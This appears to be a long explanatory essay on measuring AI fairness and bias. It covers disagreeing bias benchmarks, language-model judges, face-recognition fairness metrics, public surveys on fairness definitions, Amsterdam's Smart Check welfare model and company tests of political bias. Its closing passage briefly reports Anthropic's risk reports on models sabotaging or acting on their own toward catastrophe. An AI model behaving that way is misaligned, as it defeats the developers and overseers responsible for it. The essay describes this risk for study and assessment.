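The finding about BBQ is better supported than the one about DecodingTrust-Fair. Earlier research had already linked BBQ with reasoning, whereas the suspicion about DecodingTrust-Fair came from the same correlations that the researchers then used to test it. Neither difference is large, and since bias tests agree so poorly, many of them might look closer to a more coherent group of tests than to each other. BBQ's questions themselves make the explanation for its result convincing. When companies release a model, they report BBQ's accuracy score more often than its separate bias score, and they often report no other bias test.

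### Format and concept

Desai and colleagues could follow Campbell and Fiske's design more closely for several bias benchmarks that have separate questions about gender and race. If these benchmarks measured gender bias itself, their gender questions should rank models similarly. But the rankings from gender and race questions within one benchmark agreed more closely than the rankings from gender questions in different benchmarks. This may be because there is no single coherent concept of gender bias, a possibility Blodgett and colleagues had raised earlier.

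The researchers also compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, free text matched to a reference answer, and free text graded by another language model. They estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they split the formats only into those graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

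These figures do not come from bias tests, although the comparison of gender and race questions supports the same conclusion. Format and concept are also hard to separate completely, because a refusal test suits free-text answers scored by a grader, while a reasoning question often has one correct answer. Still, two benchmarks that share only a grading method should not agree this well if their scores mainly reflect the concepts they are named after.

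### Language models as judges

A *language model judge* is a model that scores or compares texts according to written instructions. Using one is much cheaper than paying people, and researchers usually defend the practice by showing that the model's scores correlate with human ratings. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object that the human ratings may not be valid either. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions to annotators and criteria that were defined inconsistently or not at all.

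Their main example is SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to validate these judges. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5, looking at five summaries together, and had to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Three later papers asked language models to judge fluency in SummEval:

- One wrote its own definition, which included spelling and word choice, and used a scale from 1 to 3.
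- One kept the original definition, but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which refers to a speech disorder, and used scales up to 5 and up to 100.
- One gave no definition and asked for either a score from 1 to 10 or a choice between two summaries.

A strong correlation with the human ratings would be hard to interpret in any of these cases, because the people and the models had different instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that vague tasks, where people are unsure of their ratings, can make the correlation look too high. Other studies they review found that model judges often applied a criterion differently from how the prompt described it, and mixed up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

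That might explain part of the format effect. If a judge favors certain kinds of answers regardless of subject, the benchmarks it grades could agree even when they cover different subjects. Researchers could check this by having people regrade the same answers.

Chehbouni and colleagues chose their examples from frequently cited work, so the examples don't show how common these faults are. Newer models may also follow grading instructions better, but even a model that matched human ratings perfectly would reproduce any faults in those ratings.

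### How a sharper definition changes the count

Tests can disagree even when none of them is faulty. Corvi and colleagues base their definitions of demeaning and stereotyping text on the philosopher J. L. Austin's *speech act theory*, which separates the words of an utterance, the act somebody performs by saying them, and the effects on the world. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question about ability, but the act is a request, and one effect may be that someone passes the salt.

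AI researchers use the word "harm" for what a system outputs, for its effect on people and for wider effects on society. One test of harm might count harmful sentences in a system's output, while another might ask readers whether those sentences hurt them. The results could differ even if neither test contained a mistake. Corvi and colleagues distinguish the acts of stereotyping, demeaning and *erasure* from the harm those acts cause, which is to strengthen a harmful social hierarchy. Erasure presents such a hierarchy as simpler than it is, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing."

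An older definition describes stereotyping as a fixed, overgeneralised belief about a group. It doesn't specify what stereotyping looks like in a sentence, so people who build tests from it have to rely on their own intuition and experience. Corvi and colleagues say the resulting tests vary considerably. They define a stereotype as treating some trait as a sign of genuine membership in a group. This covers negative, neutral and flattering sentences, while some other definitions focus mainly on negative ones.

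This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two chatbots produce the following numbers of stereotypes in 1,000 outputs:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile stereotypes | 2 | 10 |
| Flattering stereotypes, such as "Asian students are naturally good at maths" | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 32 | 15 |

Chatbot A looks better on a test that counts only hostile stereotypes, and chatbot B looks better on a test that counts both hostile and flattering ones. If other chatbots showed the same pattern, the two tests would correlate negatively even if both counted without error. People could still disagree about whether flattering stereotypes do enough harm to count, but they would know that this was their disagreement.

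### Face recognition

Face recognition looks like an easier case, because testers can count the errors directly. The software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. In a *false match*, it accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and in a *false non-match*, it rejects two photographs of the same person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that the international standard on demographic differences, ISO/IEC 19795-10, specifies reporting differences in both error rates by group but does not prescribe a single fairness score. Researchers have proposed several, based on differences or ratios between groups or on other measures of spread.

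An invented example shows how such scores can conflict:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (group 1 / group 2) | 0.01% / 0.10% | 0.05% / 0.05% |
| False non-match rate (group 1 / group 2) | 2% / 2% | 2% / 5% |
| Average of the two differences | 0.045 points | 1.5 points |
| Average of the two ratios | 5.5 | 1.75 |

System X is fairer by differences and system Y is fairer by ratios. The ratio result also depends on how the two types of error are weighted. If false non-matches count for 90% of the ratio score instead of half, the scores become 1.9 for X and 2.35 for Y, and X is fairer on both measures. A border agency worried about impostors and a phone maker worried about locking customers out could reasonably choose different weights.

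The threshold raises a similar problem. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) strongly discourages the older practice of setting a separate threshold for each group to maximise that group's accuracy, because it makes systems look fairer than they are. The ISO standard recommends a single threshold for everyone.

Researchers have known for some years that these scores are hard to use. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) examined two of them using error rates from 126 algorithms and proposed criteria for making such measures easier to interpret. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) reported research by the testing company Fime and academic partners showing that no single metric reliably assesses demographic bias. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree* describes a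 comparison of 19 metrics under varied conditions and concludes that the right metric depends on the type of bias. Sanon has worked at Fime, which sells testing services, so it would help if others repeated the work.

*Identifying and addressing bias in biometric systems* (Di Manno and Sanon, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers progressively altered samples from chosen demographic groups so that the software's performance changed by a controlled amount. They then checked which metrics tracked the change. Metrics with an adjustable weight between the two kinds of error were less stable than metrics without one. The researchers proposed a new metric without such a weight, but removing the weight doesn't settle how much each kind of error should matter.

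### Bad instruments or several concepts

Safety tests may correlate weakly because the concepts they measure have many sides, so Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as evidence that the tests are poorly constructed. Their example is the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn baby's health. Bias could also be a formative construct, meaning one made up of its parts. If so, tests of different parts could reasonably disagree, but that would not justify using one test to represent the whole. A company that reported only BBQ accuracy as its measure of bias would be like a doctor who checked one of the five signs and reported it as the Apgar score.

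Researchers would first have to rule out random error. Under the usual assumptions about such error, the correlation they observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. If both are 0.6, even two tests of exactly the same thing will correlate at only 0.6. Running each test several times on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from this.

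The next step would be to test each definition of stereotyping in more than one format. Researchers could write one definition that includes flattering statements and another that excludes them, then build a multiple-choice test and a free-text test for each. If tests with the same definition agree and tests with different definitions do not, the word "stereotyping" covers several concepts. If tests with the same definition still disagree, at least one test is faulty, or the definition itself combines several things. Desai and colleagues could not run this comparison on their full set of benchmarks because existing benchmarks do not vary concept and format systematically.

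Even close agreement between tests could come from a shared error, so researchers also need cases where they know the answer. They could train copies of a model to produce known amounts of hostile and flattering stereotypes, as the face-recognition researchers created known differences in performance. Failing to respond to one kind of stereotype would be a flaw in a test whose definition includes that kind, but correct for a test whose definition excludes it.

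The evidence suggests that both problems occur. The BBQ questions and the influence of format point to faulty instruments, while the split between refusal and over-refusal shows that one broad label can cover conflicting concepts. The problem seems to persist in newer models, since Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024. Their study took about 1,050 hours of computing on specialised chips, but others can use the published results. With fairly little computing, the designer of a new bias test could run it on some of the same models and check whether it ranks them more like the existing bias tests or the reasoning tests.

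## Should the people affected decide, and do they agree?

Someone has to choose a definition of stereotyping before researchers can check whether two tests of it agree. Data scientists usually make such choices, but many researchers would like the people a system scores, such as borrowers, patients and defendants, to have more say.

The people affected live with the results. A defendant whom a tool wrongly flags may go to jail, while its developers are unaffected. Those affected may also notice things that experts overlook. In one credit-scoring experiment, a participant called it "nonsense" that the model considered whether applicants had given a phone number, a feature that fairness researchers using the same data rarely examine. Choosing a metric also means choosing between values, so a statistician has no special authority to do it alone. Alexandrova's procedure for disputed value judgments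 likewise ends with deliberation that includes those affected.

These are good reasons to give people a say even if they disagree. But if they are to settle on one metric, it matters whether they agree, understand the options, and would give the same answer if the question were asked differently. By March 2021, Starke, Baleis and colleagues had found 39 studies of how people judge the fairness of automated decisions (*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2021). Almost all the studies were from Western democracies, including 23 from the United States, and they varied widely in how they defined fairness and measured opinions of it.

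### What people choose

One early experiment asked how to divide a loan. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, told 200 Americans that two people had each applied for $50,000 and that a loan officer had only $50,000 to lend. Participants saw one of four pairs of repayment rates, from 55% and 50% to 100% and 20%. They rated the fairness of giving everything to the better applicant, splitting the money equally, and splitting it in proportion to the repayment rates. For applicants with rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is:

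$50,000 × 70/(70 + 40) = $31,818 and $50,000 × 40/(70 + 40) = $18,182

Participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal split for all four pairs. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but the preference wasn't clear when the gap was wider. Saxena and colleagues took this as support for a definition of fairness that rewards people in proportion to merit. The result is hard to apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a court should detain a defendant, because the outcome can't be divided between people.

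Srivastava, Heidari and Krause tested group metrics more directly in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019). They showed 100 people predictions about reoffending and another 100 people predictions about skin cancer. Each screen showed ten imaginary people, two algorithms' predictions for them and the actual outcomes. The algorithms were equally accurate overall, and participants had to say which was "more discriminatory".

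A computer program chose up to 20 such comparisons for each participant and worked out which of four metrics best explained the answers. It started by giving each metric a probability of 25% and updated the probabilities after every answer:

P(metric | answer) = P(answer | metric) × P(metric) / P(answer)

Suppose somebody who cares about demographic parity has a 70% chance of picking algorithm 1, and somebody who cares about any of the other three metrics has a 40% chance. If the participant picks algorithm 1, the probability that they care about demographic parity rises from 25% to about 37%. The researchers matched a participant to a metric once that metric's probability passed 80%.

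The researchers had expected most people to care about error rates in the crime scenario and about equal accuracy in the cancer scenario. Instead, demographic parity matched the answers of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than 4%, and the remaining participants' answers fitted none of the four metrics. Women and men gave similar answers, as did liberals and conservatives, although 74% of the participants were liberal.

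Later studies found different preferences. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States about hiring, an art award for students and an award for employees. The most popular choice in France was to select equal numbers from each group, however many people had applied. In Japan and the United States, the most popular choice was equality of opportunity. In China, preferences varied with the scenario, but error-rate balance was the most popular overall. Country made more difference to people's choices than gender or religion. Sasaki and colleagues also cite two smaller studies, one of child welfare in the United States and one of recruitment in Germany, in which people leaned towards error-rate balance.

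*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts most sharply with the 2019 result. The researchers spent nearly two hours with each of 30 people who had no training in AI, and analysed the choices of 26. Participants studied a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad, and decided which of its 20 features to check for unfairness, which metric to use for each feature, and how much unfairness to accept. They could choose from eight metrics or describe their own.

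None of the 26 participants chose demographic parity. They paired a feature with a metric 128 times, using counterfactual fairness in 31 pairings, a custom metric in 28 and equality of opportunity in 20. Twenty participants used different metrics for different features. Most custom metrics combined existing ones. For example, some participants wanted gender to make no difference to a person's result and also wanted creditworthy men and women to have the same chance of approval. Participants checked six features on average, and 15 participants checked the phone number.

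Participants also set strict limits on the gap between groups. Developers commonly tolerate a gap of 10% or 20%, but participants who applied error-rate balance to foreign workers accepted 3.2% on average. Limits this strict can be impossible to check on small samples. Suppose a bank gives every applicant a 70% chance of approval, regardless of group. With 100 applicants in each of two groups, the approval rates will differ by more than 3.2 points about six times in ten by chance.

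The sample was small, and the researchers left out four people who thought fairness meant basing decisions on whether applicants could afford the loan. Excluding them made the analysis more coherent but removed a view of fairness that many bankers and borrowers probably hold.

### How the question moves the answer

The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the results. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was discriminatory and showed small pictures of people. With this display, participants can easily notice that an algorithm flags only black women, but working out error rates is harder. Luo and colleagues explained each metric at length, including its strengths and limitations. They also asked about a bank, not a court or a hospital.

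To rule out the effect of difficulty, Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 more people in each scenario a menu that showed the gaps between groups already calculated. Demographic parity then matched the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. The researchers describe the finding as robust to the change, but 9 of 20 is less than half, so the interface may well have mattered in the cancer scenario.

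Raising the stakes moved answers too. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose between three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Middle | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Most equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

People gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted flu severity, and more when it affected jail time than bail. The researchers interpreted this as a trade-off between accuracy and equality. But the most equal algorithm is the least accurate for women, so someone who cared only about women's health would reject it.

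Information about the groups can have a similar effect. Saxena and colleagues repeated their loan experiment with 1,800 people, telling them that one applicant was black and the other white. The proportional split was still generally the most popular. When the applicants' repayment rates were far apart, participants thought it fairer to give all the money to the applicant with the higher rate than to split it equally, but only if that applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action. Under all three definitions they tested, race makes no difference once the repayment rates are known.

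*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) varied what participants knew about each group's starting point. The 85 participants, most of whom had some technical background, rated models that detect cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on race A was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated three joint models. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other.

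When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, people preferred joint models that treated the races equally. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint model that kept the gap. Its lead was clear over the 83% model but less certain statistically over the 88% model. The result is still strange, because the 88% model is better for race B and no worse for race A. Perhaps participants doubted that such a model was possible, or perhaps, as Tong and colleagues suggest, they treated the separate models as normal and judged everything else against them. An organisation that wanted the public to endorse unequal accuracy could improve its chances by first showing people that the groups already differ.

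People's answers are more consistent than chance, however. In the survey by Sasaki and colleagues, between 30% and 40% of the people in each country chose the same metric in all three scenarios. Only about 6% would have done so if everyone had picked one of the four metrics at random each time. Many people seem to prefer one metric regardless of the scenario, but most do not apply the same metric to everything.

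### Whether people understand the options

Sasaki and colleagues tested comprehension with eight questions and analysed only the people who got at least four right. That left 1,533 of the 4,000 participants, including 241 of the 1,000 in France. Some of them may have passed by guessing. If all the questions had four options, someone who guessed every time would have about an 11% chance of passing. The French participants favoured equal numbers, which is also the easiest of the four metrics to understand. Sasaki and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, along with French policies that aim for balanced representation.

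Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested understanding in more depth. They built a dashboard that showed how fairly an algorithm suggested job vacancies to different groups, and gave it to 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers. 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that fared worst on a characteristic of their choice. But the median score on a test of how the dashboard and its metrics worked was only 40% beforehand and 43% after about 15 minutes of use. People who understood more were no better at finding the worst-off group. The only significant predictor of success the researchers report was time spent on the task.

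People who already knew something about fairness metrics felt that they understood the dashboard, but they scored hardly any better on the test than people who didn't. The staff did no better than the job seekers. Specialists can make mistakes too. Verheyden and colleagues at one point describe a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, although by their own definition a low ratio is the warning sign.

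One way around the problem is to let people start from their own ideas and leave the mathematics to a tool. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training first described in plain language what a fair credit model would do. Then, with a researcher's help, they used a program to turn their descriptions into something measurable. They could combine existing metrics, write new ones, or set rules for the model itself, such as that gender must have no influence and that being a foreign worker must count for less than credit history. With this approach, people don't have to choose from a list of metrics written by computer scientists, but the person who helps them has a good deal of influence over the definitions they end up with.

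### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The experiments involve imaginary decisions with no consequences for the participants. In Amsterdam, welfare clients could comment on a real system. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it together, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case.

The city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, in 2019. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

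Officials chose a definition of fairness called *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everybody in the group. They wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
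|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's definition) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city rejected the last measure because it thought that measure had more to do with efficiency than with harm to vulnerable groups.

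The table shows a weakness in the city's own definition. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had nothing to investigate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, it would have met its definition. But a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a comparable Dutch applicant. Welfare clients might have preferred the third measure if someone had explained the difference.

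The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent welfare clients. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. But after two more meetings, the members still opposed the project. In March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so an algorithm was "disproportionate". The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

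When the city tested the model that May, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones to be wrongly flagged. The city tried to correct this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between being non-Western and deserving investigation. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

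The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 (April to July according to Amsterdam's algorithm register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding real problems. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging people was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

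The pilot gave good grounds for the council's fear of a discriminatory computer system. But when the project ended, the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, told reporters that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that clients face. A survey asking welfare clients to choose between four fairness metrics would not have revealed any of this.

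### From a popular metric to a valid one

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate notion of fairness in a given context is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness there. Suppose 80% of a city's residents prefer demographic parity for hiring. An employer could conclude from this that demographic parity is a valid measure of fairness in hiring only if the residents understood the metric, had their preferred option on the list, and would probably have given the same answer to a differently worded question. The experiments give reasons to doubt all three conditions.

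If they all held, the survey would be good evidence of what residents mean by "fair", which is enough to validate a measure of public opinion about fairness. It wouldn't show what an employer owes its applicants, because most people in a society can approve of an unfair practice, as large majorities once approved of paying women less for the same work. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, agreement with popular judgment is closest to face validity, which a bad measure can also have.

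Asking people which definition of fairness they prefer also can't reveal a fault in the data. Even if patients had voted unanimously for calibration in the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, an auditor who checked calibration against costs would have missed the bias.

People's choices can still make a metric legitimate without making it valid. If several metrics are defensible and a public body has to use one, it has a reason to use the one chosen by the people affected. This seems the better argument for participation, since the public doesn't have to be right about fairness. The process still has to be fair, however, and critics have doubts about that too.

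### Majorities, token consultation and deliberation

A majority can choose a metric that suits itself. In the figures for the first version of Smart Check, Dutch applicants fared worse on only one measure, the share of flags that were wrong. If they outnumbered the others and voted in their own interest, they could choose that measure. The city could then satisfy it by wrongly flagging fewer Dutch applicants, but also by wrongly flagging even more non-Dutch ones. Earlier research had found that people consider a system fairer when it favours them, so in *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues did not tell participants how the model would rate them personally. This is harder to hide in a real consultation, because many people already know how they are likely to fare.

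One remedy is to require agreement within each affected group instead of an overall majority. This protects minorities but makes deadlock more likely, and somebody still has to decide which groups count. Another is to let the public choose only among metrics that respect everybody's basic rights.

Consultation can also be for show. Amsterdam's 15-member council changed the list of variables but could not stop the project, and the elected city council learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. It is reasonable not to give 15 people a veto over a policy that also concerns taxpayers and other residents, but then the elected council should have had a vote. It would also have helped to ask welfare clients whether they wanted such a system before the city spent two years on it.

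Supporters of participation can answer the worry about framing by proposing deliberation, in which participants see the same choice framed in several ways, question experts who disagree, and argue with each other before deciding. Some evidence suggests that reflection changes minds. After working through the metrics, 10 of the 26 participants in *I think this is fair* changed their order of priorities, though mostly by moving a single feature.

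In a group discussion, a confident speaker could easily mislead the others, since confidence was only weakly related to understanding among the dashboard's users. Verheyden and colleagues therefore suggest testing people's understanding first, teaching them what they have missed, and giving more weight to those who understand. The teaching is a good idea, but the weighting is more troubling because it would give less influence to people with little education, who may be the ones a welfare or credit system affects most. It might be better to keep explaining until nearly everyone passes the test, or to ask people about consequences, such as who should bear the risk of a needless home visit, and have statisticians work out which metric fits their answers.

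Verheyden and colleagues call for research on how understanding affects group decisions about fairness. A useful experiment would recruit people whom a real system will score, including enough members of each minority to form separate groups. Researchers would randomly assign some groups to deliberate for several days and others to answer a survey immediately. They would also vary the wording used to describe the decision across groups, and question everyone again some months later, after the system had made decisions about them.

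The case for letting the people affected choose the metric for that system would be strong if the groups that deliberated mostly reached the same choice whatever the wording, and if people who later received bad decisions still accepted that choice. If well-informed groups still disagreed, a public body would need a fair way to decide between their choices, because better explanations would not resolve the disagreement. If agreement disappeared when the wording changed, that would suggest that whoever wrote the question had made the choice.

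## Should developers decide, and how do they do it now?

The people who decide how to measure a system's fairness usually work for the company that builds it. Developers have a reasonable claim to this job because they know how the system works and where it tends to fail, and outsiders often don't. They also have to choose a target before release, because nobody can train a model without one. And they can correct a bad choice quickly. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm, for example, worked on a better target without waiting for a court or a legislature.

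But developers who choose the measure are choosing how their own product will be judged. The seller of the hypothetical risk tool could truthfully advertise that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, without mentioning that its false positive rate is more than twice as high for one of them.

Quick revision can also serve the developer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a dispute over the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that the third version of the policy abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility. Both descriptions could be true. Outsiders could judge such revisions better if companies reported their results under both the old and new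 rules.

### Fairness in ordinary software teams

Most developers are not famous AI companies, and many have no definition of fairness to revise. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Most worked in teams of 4 to 12, and their experience ranged from six months to 18 years. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and didn't mention fairness in the invitations because they wanted to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. The interviews averaged 45 minutes, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

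Only three participants reported using explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on general performance measures, such as accuracy, and twelve did little or no fairness evaluation. One participant said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Suppose a model is right about 90% of 900 people in one group and 50% of 100 people in another. Its overall accuracy is 86%, so it would pass that test despite being wrong about half of the smaller group.

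When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 participants left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value. One participant called it "a cherry on top of the cake". Ignorance of the metrics only partly explains this. The participant who named the most metrics, a data science manager who used demographic parity, calibration and several others, also said that fairness lost priority unless somebody had made it a product requirement. Ten participants said their organisations had no official record of fairness requirements, which makes it difficult to check later what the team meant to achieve.

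Some teams invented sensible tests of their own. One team asked a chatbot the same question as a Christian and as a Muslim, and considered the chatbot fair if the answers were equal. This test is a rough version of counterfactual fairness.

A sample this small can't show how common these habits are. Some participants worked on wireless communication or remote sensing, where fairness between groups of people may hardly arise, so having no metric was not always a failure. The interviewers also explained fairness to participants who didn't know the term, which may have made some of them sound better informed than they were. Boufaied and colleagues describe demographic parity and statistical parity as conflicting criteria, but these are two names for the same criterion.

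### Why published tests go unused

Even teams that want to measure unfairness often don't use the many tests that researchers have published. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) asked 12 practitioners why. Representational harms include demeaning and stereotyping social groups. The participants evaluated systems built on language models, such as chatbots and search engines. Six worked for large technology companies, three for AI start-ups, two for large companies in other industries and one for a nonprofit. Each gave a one-hour interview between June and August 2024.

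All 12 had decided against using some published instrument, and five had found none they could use. No instrument that participants named had more than two users among them. The reasons fell into two groups. Some instruments were not useful:

- *Validity*: many instruments did not clearly define what they measured, or measured something else. One participant examined a dataset for finding gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Half of the participants were also uneasy about public benchmarks because a model might have seen the questions in training.
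- *Specificity*: a list of racial stereotypes might have little to do with the harms a particular product causes. One participant's team needed tests for conversations in the workplace, not for general chat.
- *Interpretation*: a test produces a number, but participants often had no way to tell when that number should worry them.
- *Action*: some participants gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no clear way to reduce it.

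Practical obstacles kept participants from using other instruments that might have been useful. Customers' contracts could forbid sending data to an outside tool, and a dataset's licence could rule out commercial use. Some participants had no time to search for existing tests. One, whose company wanted about 30 cases that a system must never fail, could not see how to extract them from a large benchmark. Several said that their employers gave them little incentive to measure representational harms.

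Participants rarely rejected a test for being unreliable, although researchers have often shown that small changes in a test's setup can alter its results. Harvey and colleagues suspect that participants had usually rejected a test for other reasons before considering its reliability.

The results probably overstate the difficulty for practitioners in general. The researchers emailed 73 people they did not know and interviewed one of them. They think people who had struggled with published instruments were more likely to take part. They also built the interviews around a list of seven qualities, including validity and specificity, which may have prompted some of the answers. But the complaint about validity fits the evidence that many bias benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest.

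Many participants built their own tests from private data instead. These may suit the product better, but the public can't inspect them. Harvey and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their definitions, typical scores and advice on interpreting them, and to build tests in parts that companies can adapt and run on their own computers. This would help well-intentioned teams that are short of time, but not teams whose employers don't want to know the results.

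### Two definitions of political bias

Political bias is a harder case because customers, rivals and governments all care about the result. In October 2025, OpenAI published its method for measuring political bias in ChatGPT, and Anthropic published one for Claude the following month.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics, with different political slants | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing sides |
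| What counts against a model | Voicing its own political opinions, covering one side only, amplifying the user's political language, dismissing the user's view, or refusing without good reason | Giving one side less thorough or less willing help; the company scores refusals and failure to mention opposing views separately |
| Grader | An OpenAI model | An Anthropic model |
| Main result | GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones | Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94% |

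OpenAI judges each answer against a standard of objectivity, while Anthropic's main score compares two answers with each other. A chatbot that agrees passionately with every user, left or right, could score as even-handed on Anthropic's main measure because both sides get the same treatment, but OpenAI would count the passion as bias in both answers. If another chatbot gives calm, accurate answers to everyone but writes twice as much for one side, Anthropic's comparison is designed to detect the difference. OpenAI's method could miss it because each answer might look acceptable on its own.

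OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on which responses are included in the total. If 1% of all responses concerned politics, up to 1% of the political ones would have shown signs of bias.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%) scored slightly higher on Anthropic's test than Anthropic's own models did. A company that designed a test purely to win would probably have avoided this result. Anthropic also released the prompts and grading instructions, so rivals can repeat the test or dispute it. Still, both companies used their own models as graders and concentrated on American politics.

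In July 2025, a US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. That December, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Its guidance relied mainly on documentation from vendors and set no minimum score, so companies kept much of their freedom to decide how to measure neutrality. The order's definition of neutrality is also open to dispute, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Someone who thinks that label is partisan would not accept that a model is neutral just because it satisfies the order.

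### A developer's claim of "low risk"

Anyone can see how a chatbot answers political questions by asking it some, but there is no way to look up how likely a company's models are to cause a catastrophe, so a rating of that risk depends almost entirely on argument.

Anthropic has published several such ratings. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's deployed models pose a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a review for cybersecurity readers. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

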